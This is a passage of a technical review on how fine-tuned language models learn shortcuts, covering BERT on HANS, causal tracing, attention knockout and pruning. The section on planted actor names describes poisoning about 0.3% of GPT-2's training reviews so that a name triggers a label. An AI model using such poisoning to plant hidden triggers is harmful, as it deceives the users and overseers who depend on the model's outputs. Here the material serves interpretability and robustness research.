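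The spread also shows that a gap in BERT's pretraining can't explain why some runs scored close to zero, since the best and worst models started from the same pretrained weights and trained on the same examples. The best model was clearly using something besides overlap. All 100 models were right on at least 93% of the entailed lexical-overlap pairs, so the best one answered "non-entailment" on 55% of the pairs where that was correct and on at most 7% of those where it was not. It need not have been using syntax, though, because the two kinds of pair come from different templates.

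### Missing information or a missed connection

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min et al., 2020) sets out two explanations for BERT's failure. Under the *representational inadequacy* hypothesis, pretraining never gave BERT the syntactic information it needs. Under the *missed connection* hypothesis, which describes a bypass in the sense used here, BERT extracts this information but doesn't use it, because too few MNLI examples show that it matters for the task.

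The two hypotheses predict different responses to extra training data. If BERT lacks the information, it has to learn from scratch how each grammatical construction affects entailment, which should take many examples and help little with other constructions. If only the connection is missing, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on several. The HANS paper had already shown that adding 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set raised BERT's score to about 100%, but so many examples might have taught it the templates from scratch.

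Min and colleagues added far fewer. They took sentences from MNLI, swapped subject and object, and labelled the result as not entailed. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 such pairs and fine-tuned BERT 15 times with each. Even the largest set is only about 0.3% of the size of MNLI. The table gives average accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs:

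| Type of pair | None added | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| – subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| – prepositional phrase | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| – relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| – conjunction | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| – passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| All subsequence | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
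| All constituent | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. As a control, Min and colleagues added pairs with shuffled words and random labels, but this did not reliably help.

The gains on relative clauses and prepositional phrases are the main evidence for a missed connection. The added pairs were not designed to target either construction, and a few hundred swapped sentences could hardly have taught BERT how either one works.

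Part of the improvement came only from the models answering "entailment" less often, since their accuracy on entailed lexical-overlap pairs fell from 96% to 77%. But they also got better at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. Without added examples, they answered "non-entailment" for 28% of the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs and 4% of the entailed ones, a gap of 24 percentage points. With 1,215 added examples, the figures were 73% and 23%, a gap of 50 points.

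Passives are the exception. After the largest addition, the models labelled 13% of the passive pairs "non-entailment" where that was right, and 33% of those where it was wrong. They may have partly learned a cruder rule, that nouns changing places means non-entailment. This rule fails for "The authors were supported by the tourists", which does entail "The tourists supported the authors". It can't explain the gain on relative clauses, because "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw" does not entail "The banker called the tourists" even though the two nouns keep their order.

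Min and colleagues conclude that both hypotheses may be partly right, and that BERT may lack the information it needs for passives. The small gains on subsequence and constituent pairs are harder to interpret, because BERT may lack the relevant knowledge there too, or it may need a few examples of those kinds to use that knowledge in the task.

### Late improvement and rare counterexamples

MNLI itself contains some pairs that could make this connection. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that models learn from them slowly. Developers usually fine-tune for three or four epochs (passes through the data), but Tu and colleagues continued for 20. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. It averaged 62.5% on HANS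 as a whole, compared with 53.8% in earlier work and 50% for a model that always answers "entailment".

Pretraining helped the models learn from rare counterexamples, but the improvement depended on having those examples in the training set. Tu and colleagues counted 727 non-entailed pairs with complete word overlap in MNLI (other researchers count fewer, probably because they match words differently). Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from the training set, starting with those that had the most overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, until most pretrained models did no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not have this effect.

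This slow improvement matches the two-weight example in the previous section. In BERT, the training error on high-overlap, non-entailed pairs took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Accuracy on new pairs of this kind also rose until about epoch 10, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) reproduced the late rise in accuracy, then pruned their models to study the mechanism.

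The 100 models above had trained for only three epochs, so some of the variation among them may reflect different stages of a slow improvement, although the separate basins suggest that timing wasn't the only cause. Either way, a developer who stops training once MNLI accuracy levels off will often stop too early.

More pretraining and larger models also helped. The large version of BERT scored 71.4% on HANS, and the large version of RoBERTa, which has the same design but was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%. The gains were much smaller on PAWS, a conflict test for recognising paraphrases, with pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?". When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, all quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. By Min and colleagues'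 reasoning, such slow learning suggests that the models lacked some of the information PAWS requires.

### Larger language models

Newer models do better than BERT on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI, but they still fail often. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both have roughly 70 times as many parameters as the standard BERT. They scored 92.0% and 92.8% on MNLI and over 99% on entailed HANS pairs, but only 39.2% and 45.1% on non-entailed ones, where BERT averaged 12% in the original HANS experiment. Training on all of MNLI, which contains more counterexamples, might have produced better results. Without HANS scores from before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether fine-tuning caused the failures.

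Counterexamples matter for models of this size too. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) further fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on artificial pairs chosen so that complete word overlap occurred only in entailed pairs. The model's accuracy on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs in HANS dropped towards zero. Fine-tuning on artificial pairs not selected this way did not consistently make the model worse.

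Gao and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 examples in which the output was both the first number plus two and the second number minus two, so two rules fitted equally well. On new inputs where the rules give different answers, such as 17 and 5 (19 under the first rule, 3 under the second), 65.3% of the model's answers followed the first rule and 34.7% the second. Nobody seems to have repeated the 100-run experiment on a model this large. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several random seeds are rare for large models because of the cost.

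Gao and colleagues ran another experiment in which the fine-tuned model more clearly had the information it failed to use. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose between five diagnoses based on artificial patient histories. Some of the training histories included an early suggested diagnosis, which was right 70% of the time but added no clinical evidence. The fine-tuned model diagnosed 65.8% of new histories correctly when they contained no suggestion, but only 37.0% when the same histories included a misleading one. It could evidently interpret many of these histories, but the suggestion changed its answer. It may have tended to follow suggestions even before fine-tuning.

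*Shortcuts in the Tail* (Sun and Troitskii, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. Sun and Troitskii added a marker to the start of every negative film review in a training set and to none of the positive ones, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B to classify the reviews. On a test set balanced so that the marker did not help, the original model scored about 87% and the fine-tuned one about 51%, close to chance. Fine-tuning clearly caused the failure, since the original model could already do the task. The training reviews still expressed opinions, so a model that kept using those opinions could also have fitted the data, although Sun and Troitskii describe the marker as the only signal available to learn. However, the marker was artificial and had no exceptions, which is also the worst case in theory.

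Some shortcuts don't require fine-tuning. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all nouns from NLI pairs and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept. The large models prompted to answer directly kept 36–70% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset of examples written to fool strong models. A fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% and 24%. The models don't seem to have memorised MNLI, since the same pattern appeared on newly written pairs. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned before answering, kept similar shares on both datasets (43% and 38%), but this comparison used only the first 400 items per task. These results show that cues in MNLI are often enough to produce the right answer, but not that the models rely on those cues when the nouns are present.

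Accidental cues also affect the chatbots that companies release. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for such failures in models including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, and traced failures in the open model Tülu 3 to its fine-tuning data. Developers assemble this data from many datasets, and a model can learn to associate a dataset's style or format with the behaviour that dataset trains. As a result, some models reject true facts when a question has a particular format.

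### What answers alone leave open

Behavioural tests can show that a cue influences a model's answers. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, searched MNLI for surface patterns that predict a label, then edited sentence pairs to remove each pattern without changing the correct answer. If the model's confidence in the associated label fell, the model had been relying on the pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns they examined and RoBERTa on only six, although both had trained on the same data. A correlation in the training set therefore does not by itself show that a model uses it.

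Even this test reveals little about what happens inside the model. The HANS paper also tested an older model that receives no information about word order, so it can't distinguish "The doctor saw the lawyer" from "The lawyer saw the doctor". It scored 0% on examples with the subject and object swapped, as did BERT.

The experiment by Min and colleagues makes it unlikely that BERT failed for the same reason, but their added examples also changed its weights. The experiment therefore shows that pretrained BERT could quickly learn to use syntactic information, but it doesn't show what happens to that information when BERT is fine-tuned on MNLI alone. That model's failures are consistent with it bypassing the syntactic computation, but the computation may still have affected the answer and been outweighed by word overlap. Researchers have to intervene on the fine-tuned model's activations to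 tell which happened.

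## Causal tracing of shortcuts in fine-tuned classifiers

Two studies have traced how a shortcut cue reaches the answer inside a fine-tuned classifier. The first traces an actor's name through GPT-2. The second examines a newer model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description, and often chooses by name when the two conflict. Only the second study compares the model before and after fine-tuning.

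### How much a planted name matters

Eshuijs and colleagues shortened film reviews from a public collection to about two sentences each, using 24,862 for training, 2,190 for validation and about 10,000 for testing. In a few positive training reviews, they replaced the actor's name with that of one arbitrarily chosen actor (the "positive name"), and in a few negative ones with that of another (the "negative name"). The test set contained each review three times, once with the original name, once with the positive name and once with the negative name.

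Planting the names in about 0.3% of the training reviews, or 72 reviews, was enough to change many answers. The table shows averages over four training runs with different pairs of actors:

| Name in the test review | Positive reviews labelled positive | Negative reviews labelled positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positive name | 96.8% | 66.6% |
| Original name | 84.1% | 30.1% |
| Negative name | 54.3% | 12.6% |

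When the name contradicted the review, accuracy fell by 30 points on positive reviews and 36 points on negative ones, an average of 33.

The effect grew quickly with the names' frequency. When names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misclassified nearly every review in which the name and the opinion conflicted. At 0.1%, or about 24 reviews, two of the four positive names lowered accuracy on negative reviews by about 15 points, and the other two by less than 1. At 0.01%, or two to three reviews, no positive name lowered accuracy by more than 6 points. GPT-2's pretraining data almost certainly included these actors, so the small effect at 0.01% suggests that fine-tuning, rather than an existing association, caused most of the effect at higher frequencies. Eshuijs and colleagues did not trace the path in the original GPT-2, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning built a new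 path or strengthened a weak existing one.

They also planted names that matched the label only some of the time. At a frequency of 0.1%, a name that matched in 80% of cases still lowered accuracy by 4 points on the reviews it contradicted. This is less surprising given that the classifier got only 77% of the reviews with original names right, so the planted name was about as reliable as its predictions from the two sentences.

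Planted names can show how a shortcut works, but not how often ordinary data produce one. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their automated search for surface patterns to two ordinary sets of film reviews, including the one Eshuijs and colleagues used, and found no pattern that the classifiers relied on. Their search can miss patterns because it tests only those that a language model proposes and can express as short code.

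### From the name to the label

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the name's effect by path patching on 200 positive reviews that contained the negative name. They ran each review twice, once unchanged and once with the name replaced by a random one of the same gender and token count. They then repeated the first run, but replaced one component's direct contribution to the output with its contribution from the second run, and measured how much this changed the gap between the two labels' logits.

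Only a few attention heads in the last layers had a large effect. Eshuijs and colleagues call these *label heads*. The most important was head 11.2 (head 2 in layer 11, the last of GPT-2's 12 layers, counting from zero). Heads 10.10 and 10.6 contributed less, and no MLP layer had a significant direct effect. Head 11.2 attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed more strongly towards a label.

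In a second round of patching, Eshuijs and colleagues looked for the source of the label heads' information. An attention head uses *keys* to determine which positions it reads from and *values* to determine what it copies from them. When the researchers replaced the contributions of earlier components to the label heads' values, the first MLP layer had the largest effect, and many later MLP layers had smaller ones. Patching the keys gave nearly the same result. In the main path, therefore, the first MLP layer adds features of the name to the residual stream at the name's position, and the label heads copy this information to the last position, where it shifts the answer.

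Eshuijs and colleagues then tested how much of the name's effect this path could produce alone. The classifier got 83.1% of positive reviews right when they contained a random name and 63.5% when they contained the negative name. Keeping the random name but copying in the negative name's activations along the traced path lowered accuracy to 72.1%, which accounts for 57% of the full drop. On negative reviews, where the negative name makes the right answer more likely, the path reproduced 69% of the effect. The rest of the effect must travel another way, perhaps through the later MLP layers.

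Across models trained with different actors and name frequencies, the important heads were in the last few layers, but they weren't always the same heads. The more often the name appeared in training, the fewer components carried its effect.

Paths of this kind also carry legitimate evidence. Eshuijs and colleagues developed a method that scores each word by what such late heads copy from it. On reviews without planted names, it picked out words such as "good" and "bless". It also picked out the "10" in a rating of "4/10", which is arguably a shortcut. A two-step path from a word to the label is not enough alone to show that the classifier is using a shortcut.

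### Whether the classifier still uses the review

Eshuijs and colleagues describe the label heads as making premature decisions that bypass the analysis of context. This is a fair description of the path from the name itself, because each position in GPT-2 receives information only from earlier ones, so the features at the name's position can't reflect anything later in the review. But the label heads write to the end of the prompt, after the whole review, where other components can add the critic's opinion.

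The first table shows that when names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, the name often outweighed the opinion but did not bypass it. With the negative name in place, the classifier labelled 54.3% of the positive reviews positive but only 12.6% of the negative ones, a difference of 42 percentage points, compared with 54 points for the original names. When names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the opinion made a difference of only 1 to 7 points in reviews with the positive name. That comes close to a bypass, although the opinion may still have changed the logits without changing which label scored higher.

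Disabling the label heads gives more direct evidence that the classifier could still judge the reviews. Accuracy on positive reviews with the negative name rose from 62.9% to 81.4%, close to the model's 82.2% with the original names. On negative reviews with the positive name, it rose from 31.6% to 61.8%, still 11 points below its level with the original names. The average drop caused by a contradictory name shrank from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original names hardly changed. Disabling heads does not train the model, so the fine-tuned classifier must already have been able to classify these reviews correctly.

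Eshuijs and colleagues report no comparison with disabling random heads from the same layers, which is a weakness. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) shows why such controls matter. A score used to find heads responsible for social bias depended mainly on which prompt the model had received, and disabling the heads it selected did not make the answers fairer. Eshuijs and colleagues have better evidence for their heads, because path patching had linked heads of this kind to the name before they disabled any. Disabling heads that compute shallow features can also lower OOD accuracy, as the BERT experiments in the next section show.

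### Option names that override descriptions

Laya, the model in the second study, is one of the small models that companies began releasing in 2026 for tasks such as sorting customer messages. It has 421 million parameters and does not generate text. Given a text, a question and a set of options, it assigns each option a probability. Each option has a short name, such as "billing", and a description, such as "invoices, payments and refunds". The name is a shortcut cue because it usually points to the right option, although the description determines which option is correct.

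Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, measured how much option names affect Laya's choices. They swapped the names of the two options in 1,200 questions and left the descriptions unchanged. Laya switched to the other description in 76.9% of cases when the names were "yes" and "no", but in only 6.5% when they were "0" and "1".

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. Their conflict test moves each option's name to the next option's description. Suppose a customer asks about an invoice and the options are "billing", "technical" and "other". After the move, the name "billing" belongs to the description of technical problems, and the description about invoices has the name "other". On 951 such questions, the released version of Laya chose the option with the right name 52.7% of the time and the one with the right description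 29.8%.

Khan and colleagues then fine-tuned Laya on 2,818 examples in which names and descriptions agreed. Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 69.9% to 86.4%, while the share of conflicts in which the model followed the name rose only from 52.7% to 58.8%, so nearly all of the shortcut was there before this fine-tuning. Even this small increase may be due to chance, since three more training runs with different random seeds gave 47.8%, 54.6% and 55.8%, for an average of about 54% across the four runs.

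The fine-tuned model could use the descriptions. It got 85.3% of the questions right when letters replaced the names, and 83.8% when it had the names but no descriptions. Either source alone was almost enough, so we can't tell from ordinary accuracy which one the model relied on.

### Attention knockout

Laya puts a marker token in front of each option and computes the option's score from the marker's final vector. Information about the name has to reach the marker through attention, and *attention knockout* can cut that connection. To decide how much position $i$ receives from position $j$, an attention head computes a score $s_{ij}$ and converts it into a weight:

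$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so nothing passes directly from $j$ to $i$ through that head. The head still moves information between all other pairs of positions, whereas ablating the head would remove its whole contribution.

Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name, in all heads of four consecutive layers at a time, on a sample of 320 conflicts split equally among four question types. Blocking layers 14 to 17 of the 28 layers (again counting from zero) reduced name-following in the fine-tuned model from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%. The model mostly switched to the right answer. On the two question types that Khan and colleagues had not used to select components, the share of conflicts it answered correctly rose from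 23.1% to 77.5%.

General damage to these layers can't explain the result. Blocking the marker's attention to the question, the text or the other options changed name-following by at most 6 points, whichever four layers they chose. Blocking its attention to the description in layers 14 to 17 raised name-following to 86.2%, so the descriptions had been countering the names' influence on the answers. As with the actors' names at a frequency of 0.3%, the model still used the intended evidence but gave more weight to the cue.

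In Laya, the effect is spread over many heads. None of its 448 heads individually changed name-following by more than 8.8 points. On the two question types not used for selection, ablating the ten most important heads reduced name-following from 75.0% to 66.9%, compared with 73.6% for ten random heads. Ablating the top 80 reduced it to 29.4% but also lowered ordinary accuracy from 90.3% to 41.9%, so disabling heads, which worked well for the actors' names, would be a poor remedy here. A head's attention to the names was almost uncorrelated with its importance (correlation 0.01).

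A probe could already identify an option's name from its marker with at least 90% accuracy in the first layer. But blocking the marker's attention to the name in the early layers (0 to 7) changed name-following by no more than 0.6 points. The information was present at the marker long before the model used it for this decision, so a probe would have identified the wrong layers.

Khan and colleagues wrote down twelve numerical predictions before running the experiments, and nine failed. They had expected the markers to read the names in the first third of the network. They had also expected ten heads to account for at least half of the summed effect of all heads, but the figure was 29%. These failures suggest that even informed guesses about where a shortcut is located are unreliable, though they don't cast doubt on the measurements.

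### What training on randomised names changes

Sun and colleagues had suggested randomising option names during training so that a model learns to follow the descriptions. Khan and colleagues tried this by adding renamed copies of 30% of the multiple-option questions to their fine-tuning data. In each copy, they either replaced the names with letters, numbers or random strings, or attached the names to the wrong descriptions. The model then followed the name in only 10.9% of the 951 conflicts, and its ordinary accuracy was 87.5%, slightly higher than without the renamed copies.

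The misplaced names made the difference. A model trained with only the meaningless replacements still followed the name in 51.6% of conflicts, compared with 6.8% for a model trained with only the misplaced names. This fits the earlier argument about exceptions, because a meaningless name only removes the cue from an example, whereas a misplaced name makes the cue wrong.

Khan and colleagues then repeated the knockout to find out what had happened to the path from the names. The table gives the share of the 320 conflicts in which each model followed the name. The last two columns show the effect of blocking the marker's attention in layers 14 to 17.

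| Model | Nothing blocked | Name blocked | Description blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Laya | 54.1% | 28.1% | 63.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.9% | 16.2% | 86.2% |
| Fine-tuning with randomised names | 11.2% | 4.7% | 55.9% |

With the descriptions blocked, the model trained on randomised names went back to following names in 55.9% of conflicts, about as often as the released Laya with nothing blocked. Fine-tuning had left the name-reading path in place. Khan and colleagues conclude that the descriptions now outweigh the names. Another possibility is that the model falls back on names only when no description reaches the marker, a situation the knockout creates. But blocking the names reduced name-following from 11.2% to 4.7%, so the names still had some influence when the descriptions were available. This supports Khan and colleagues' explanation, at least partly.

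Khan and colleagues also copied parts of the model trained on randomised names into the plain fine-tuned one. Copying either half of the encoder's layers produced about two thirds of the full reduction in name-following. Copying only the final layers that turn marker vectors into scores produced none, so the remedy depended on changes within the encoder. In a second pair of models, the two halves produced 21% and 45% of the full reduction, so the exact contribution of each half is uncertain.

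The remedy was weaker on unfamiliar question types. For that second pair, Khan and colleagues left two of the four types out of the fine-tuning data. On the types that remained, randomised names reduced name-following from 53.7% to 9.2% of conflicts. On the types left out, they reduced it from 68.2% to 27.3%. The models had apparently learned a preference for descriptions that only partly carried over to new question types.

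All of these figures come from synthetic data. One language model wrote and labelled the texts, although a second model agreed with 94–99% of the labels. The inputs averaged only 101 tokens, including the options. For one of the four question types, the original descriptions just repeated the names. The model might use names and descriptions differently with longer documents and more complicated rules.

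Users can also deal with the problem without training the model. Sun and colleagues recommend meaningless option names, so that only the descriptions carry meaning. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026) removed the names from Laya's input. This raised the accuracy of one version of Laya from 74.2% to 89.1% when only the descriptions contained the rule, but lowered it from 84.9% to 80.7% on ordinary classification tasks, where the names had been useful evidence.

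### Where the shortcuts came from

The released Laya was trained from ModernBERT, a pretrained language model. Comparing Laya with its fine-tuned versions therefore can't show whether the path from the names began in ModernBERT's pretraining or in the training that turned ModernBERT into Laya.

An experiment by Azizi and colleagues suggests that a model doesn't need training on option names to follow them. VON, a similar model also built on ModernBERT, normally receives only the descriptions. When they added the names to its input without changing any weights, its accuracy fell from 85.1% with no names to 22.8% with contradictory ones. VON can match a text to a description, and it apparently applies the same ability to a name.

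Earlier training probably strengthened the effect in Laya. Sun and colleagues found that swapping a pair of opposite names changed 47% of Laya's decisions when it had never produced those names in training (such as "rejected" and "accepted"), and 63% when it had ("yes/no" and "false/true").

The different origins of the two shortcuts make sense. An actor's name does not itself indicate whether a review is positive, so a classifier has to learn that association mainly from the fine-tuning data. The word "billing" already has a meaning that suits the task, and fine-tuning on data in which names and descriptions agree does not train the model to stop using it.

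### Short paths can end late

Both traced routes have few steps, but neither is confined to the early layers. The main path in GPT-2 passes through two of 24 blocks, one in the first layer and one near the end. In Laya, the decisive step is a single transfer from the name to the marker, midway through the network. A search limited to early layers would miss the decisive step in both models.

Fine-tuning may also produce this arrangement easily. GPT-2 already has distinctive features for well-known names from pretraining, so fine-tuning may only have to change how a few late heads use them. That would explain why 72 reviews were enough, but testing it would require tracing the same path in GPT-2 before fine-tuning.

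The full route in Laya is probably longer than the step that Khan and colleagues found. To choose "billing" for a message about an invoice, the model has to identify the message's topic. Blocking the markers' attention to the text in all 28 layers did not reduce ordinary accuracy, so the comparison between text and option probably happens at the option's own tokens before the marker reads them. The model still processes the text but makes little use of the description. An actor's name is a much cruder cue, since it pushes the classifier towards the same label in any review.

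### When one circuit contains several mechanisms

Some methods for tracing circuits can make a computation look bypassed when it isn't, as the section on two-step questions explains. They can also make a shortcut and the intended computation look like a single mechanism.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied this merging in automated *circuit discovery*. These methods estimate how much each connection contributes to the network's answer on each example, average the estimates over a dataset, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Suppose the network uses one path for half of the examples and another path for the rest. A connection that scores 1 on one half and 0 on the other averages 0.5, which may well be enough to keep it. The method then returns a single circuit containing both paths.

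To test this, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks in equal parts. One was addition, as in "10 + 50 =", and the other was recalling which object was in which box. They measured how well a circuit $C$ reproduces the behaviour of the whole model $G$ by its *faithfulness*:

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the logits of the right answer and a wrong one, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit that matches the whole model scores 1, and one that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave these results, with each circuit limited to 5% of the model's connections:

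| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works for the other task, so the model must handle the two differently. The circuit from the mixed data scores well on both tasks, but 15% of its connections occur only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. Someone who saw only its scores could mistake it for one general mechanism.

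Merging can also happen within what people would consider one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, which differed in features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. Each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one circuit worked for both variants, and in the other 7 neither did. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task, but only 0.27 when the question concerned the eighth object.

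Researchers who searched for a "sentiment circuit" using film reviews that contain the planted names might find a highly faithful circuit without realising that it combines a path from the name with a path from the critic's opinion. Eshuijs and colleagues reduced this risk by changing only the name between their two runs, which isolates the name's effect. But they too averaged over reviews. Their path reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews, so it could carry part of the name's effect in every review, or all of it in some reviews and little in others.

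The results for Laya also vary between inputs. The plain fine-tuned model followed the name in 41.9% of conflicts about departments and 93.7% of conflicts about sentiment. Khan and colleagues have some evidence that they did not merge different mechanisms, because blocking the same layers worked on the question types they had used to select those layers and on the other two. This shows that the reading step happens in similar layers for different kinds of question, though the processing before it may still differ.

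Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by the connections that matter for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. This method cleanly separated examples of different tasks. In all seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit had worked for the other, it also put most examples of the two variants into different groups. For the remaining pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Researchers who already suspect a shortcut can instead group the inputs by whether the cue and the intended rule agree on the label, then trace the paths separately in each group.

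## Pruning experiments: whether general solutions compete with shortcuts or build on them

When Eshuijs and colleagues disabled the heads that carried the actor's name, GPT-2 mostly went back to judging the reviews correctly. But removing heads that detect repeated words from BERT fine-tuned on MNLI makes the model fail on conflicts it used to get right.

These results fit different accounts of how a network comes to generalise. According to the *competing subnetworks* hypothesis, the network contains separate sets of components for the shortcut and the general solution, and training determines which set controls the answer. According to the *heuristic core* hypothesis, the network first learns components that compute shallow features, then adds others that use those features to compute something more general. Deleting the shallow components should improve generalisation if the two sets compete,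 and worsen it if the general solution needs them.

The idea of competition comes from research on *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later, often suddenly, gets new examples right. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on strings of 40 values, each $+1$ or $-1$, where the label was the product of three of them. While the network was memorising, its predictions depended on many neurons. When it began to generalise, the weights of only six or eight neurons grew rapidly and those neurons came to determine its predictions, while the weights of the others shrank.

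### Pruning a fine-tuned BERT

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether BERT's late improvement on HANS happens in the same way. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, froze its weights, and searched for subsets of its 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers that could reproduce its answers. Each component $i$ has a mask value $z_i$ between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), and contributes

$$z_i\,a_i(x) + (1-z_i)\,\bar a_i$$

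where $a_i(x)$ is its normal output and $\bar a_i$ its average output over the training data. Gradient descent changes only the masks, to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{full},\text{pruned}) + \lambda_1(t-s) + \lambda_2(t-s)^2$$

The first term measures how much the pruned model's predictions differ from the full model's. The other two push $t$, the share of components removed so far, towards the target share $s$. At the end, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the search with 12 random seeds at each pruning level.

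With half of the components removed, all 12 subnetworks stayed within about 3 points of the full model's accuracy on MNLI, but their accuracy on HANS pairs such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The actor ran" ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. Some did better than the full model, which got 33.0% of these pairs right. The subnetworks also kept different abilities. The one that scored 50.2% on the "if" pairs scored only 19.5% on pairs with swapped subjects and objects, while another scored 18.0% on the "if" pairs and 41.4% on the swapped ones. A single fine-tuned model therefore contains subnetworks that differ in much the same way as the 100 separately fine-tuned models.

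At 70% pruning, the subnetworks still scored 74–76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on nearly every type of non-entailed HANS pair.

Nine attention heads appeared in every subnetwork at both pruning levels. If the general solution were separate from the shortcut, the subnetworks that partly generalised should have had little in common with those that didn't. Randomly pruning 70% of the 144 heads would leave an average of only $144\times0.3^{12}\approx0.00008$ heads common to all 12 subnetworks, but exceeding this figure is weak evidence because all the subnetworks were selected to reproduce the same model's answers. Stronger evidence is that Bhaskar and colleagues found the same nine heads when they pruned the checkpoint from just before BERT began to improve on HANS, so the general solution did not replace them.

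They also tracked the model's *effective size*, the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a given dataset is within 3 points of the full model's. In grokking, the number of neurons the network needs drops sharply when it generalises. But as BERT improved, its effective size stayed roughly constant on MNLI and rose steeply on HANS. This is evidence against BERT switching to a smaller, general subnetwork. It is weaker evidence that the new components build on the old ones, because some growth on HANS is almost inevitable. Before BERT generalises, it labels nearly all of these HANS pairs "entailment", and a very small subnetwork can do the same.

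### Removing the shallow heads

Four of the nine heads attend mainly between words that occur in both sentences. Most of the others attend to a neighbouring token or to the marker that separates the sentences. To find out what the rest of the model uses these heads for, Bhaskar and colleagues removed each one from the full model, then removed three of them together. The HANS columns show accuracy on non-entailed pairs:

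| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | Prepositional phrase | Sentence with "if" | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 73.5% | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4% | 70.3% | 58.6% | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5% | 68.6% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 41.8% | 21.2% | 12.7% |
| All three | 80.4% | 3.6% | 11.1% | 20.1% | 4.7% |

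Removing all three heads lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on MNLI and 83.1 points on the swapped pairs. General damage can't explain this difference. Nor can the loss of a few heads, since removing a head outside the core lowered accuracy on the swapped pairs by an average of only 0.5 points. Without the three heads, the model labelled 96.4% of the swapped pairs "entailment", whereas removing heads that served only the shortcut should have left the general solution in control.

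The likely reason is that the general solution needs to know which words match. To see that "The doctor advised the president" does not entail "The president advised the doctor", the model has to find each noun's counterpart in the other sentence and compare their roles. The shortcut needs only the matches. As a simplified example, suppose the model answers "entailment" whenever this score is positive:

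$$0.5 + m - 2\,m\,r$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the model has matched the words and 0 if it hasn't, and $r$ is 1 if the matched words have changed roles. For a swapped pair, the score is $-0.5$, which gives the right answer. Without the matching heads, $m=0$ and the score is $0.5$ for every pair. Deleting the shared feature removes both the shortcut and the correction, so the model gives its default answer.

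Erasing the shortcut's information from a model's activations can also lower accuracy on some examples. When Ravuru and Srivastava did this to BERT, accuracy on non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to 50.2%, but accuracy on entailed HANS pairs fell from about 99% to 72%. In RoBERTa, accuracy on the entailed pairs fell to 59%.

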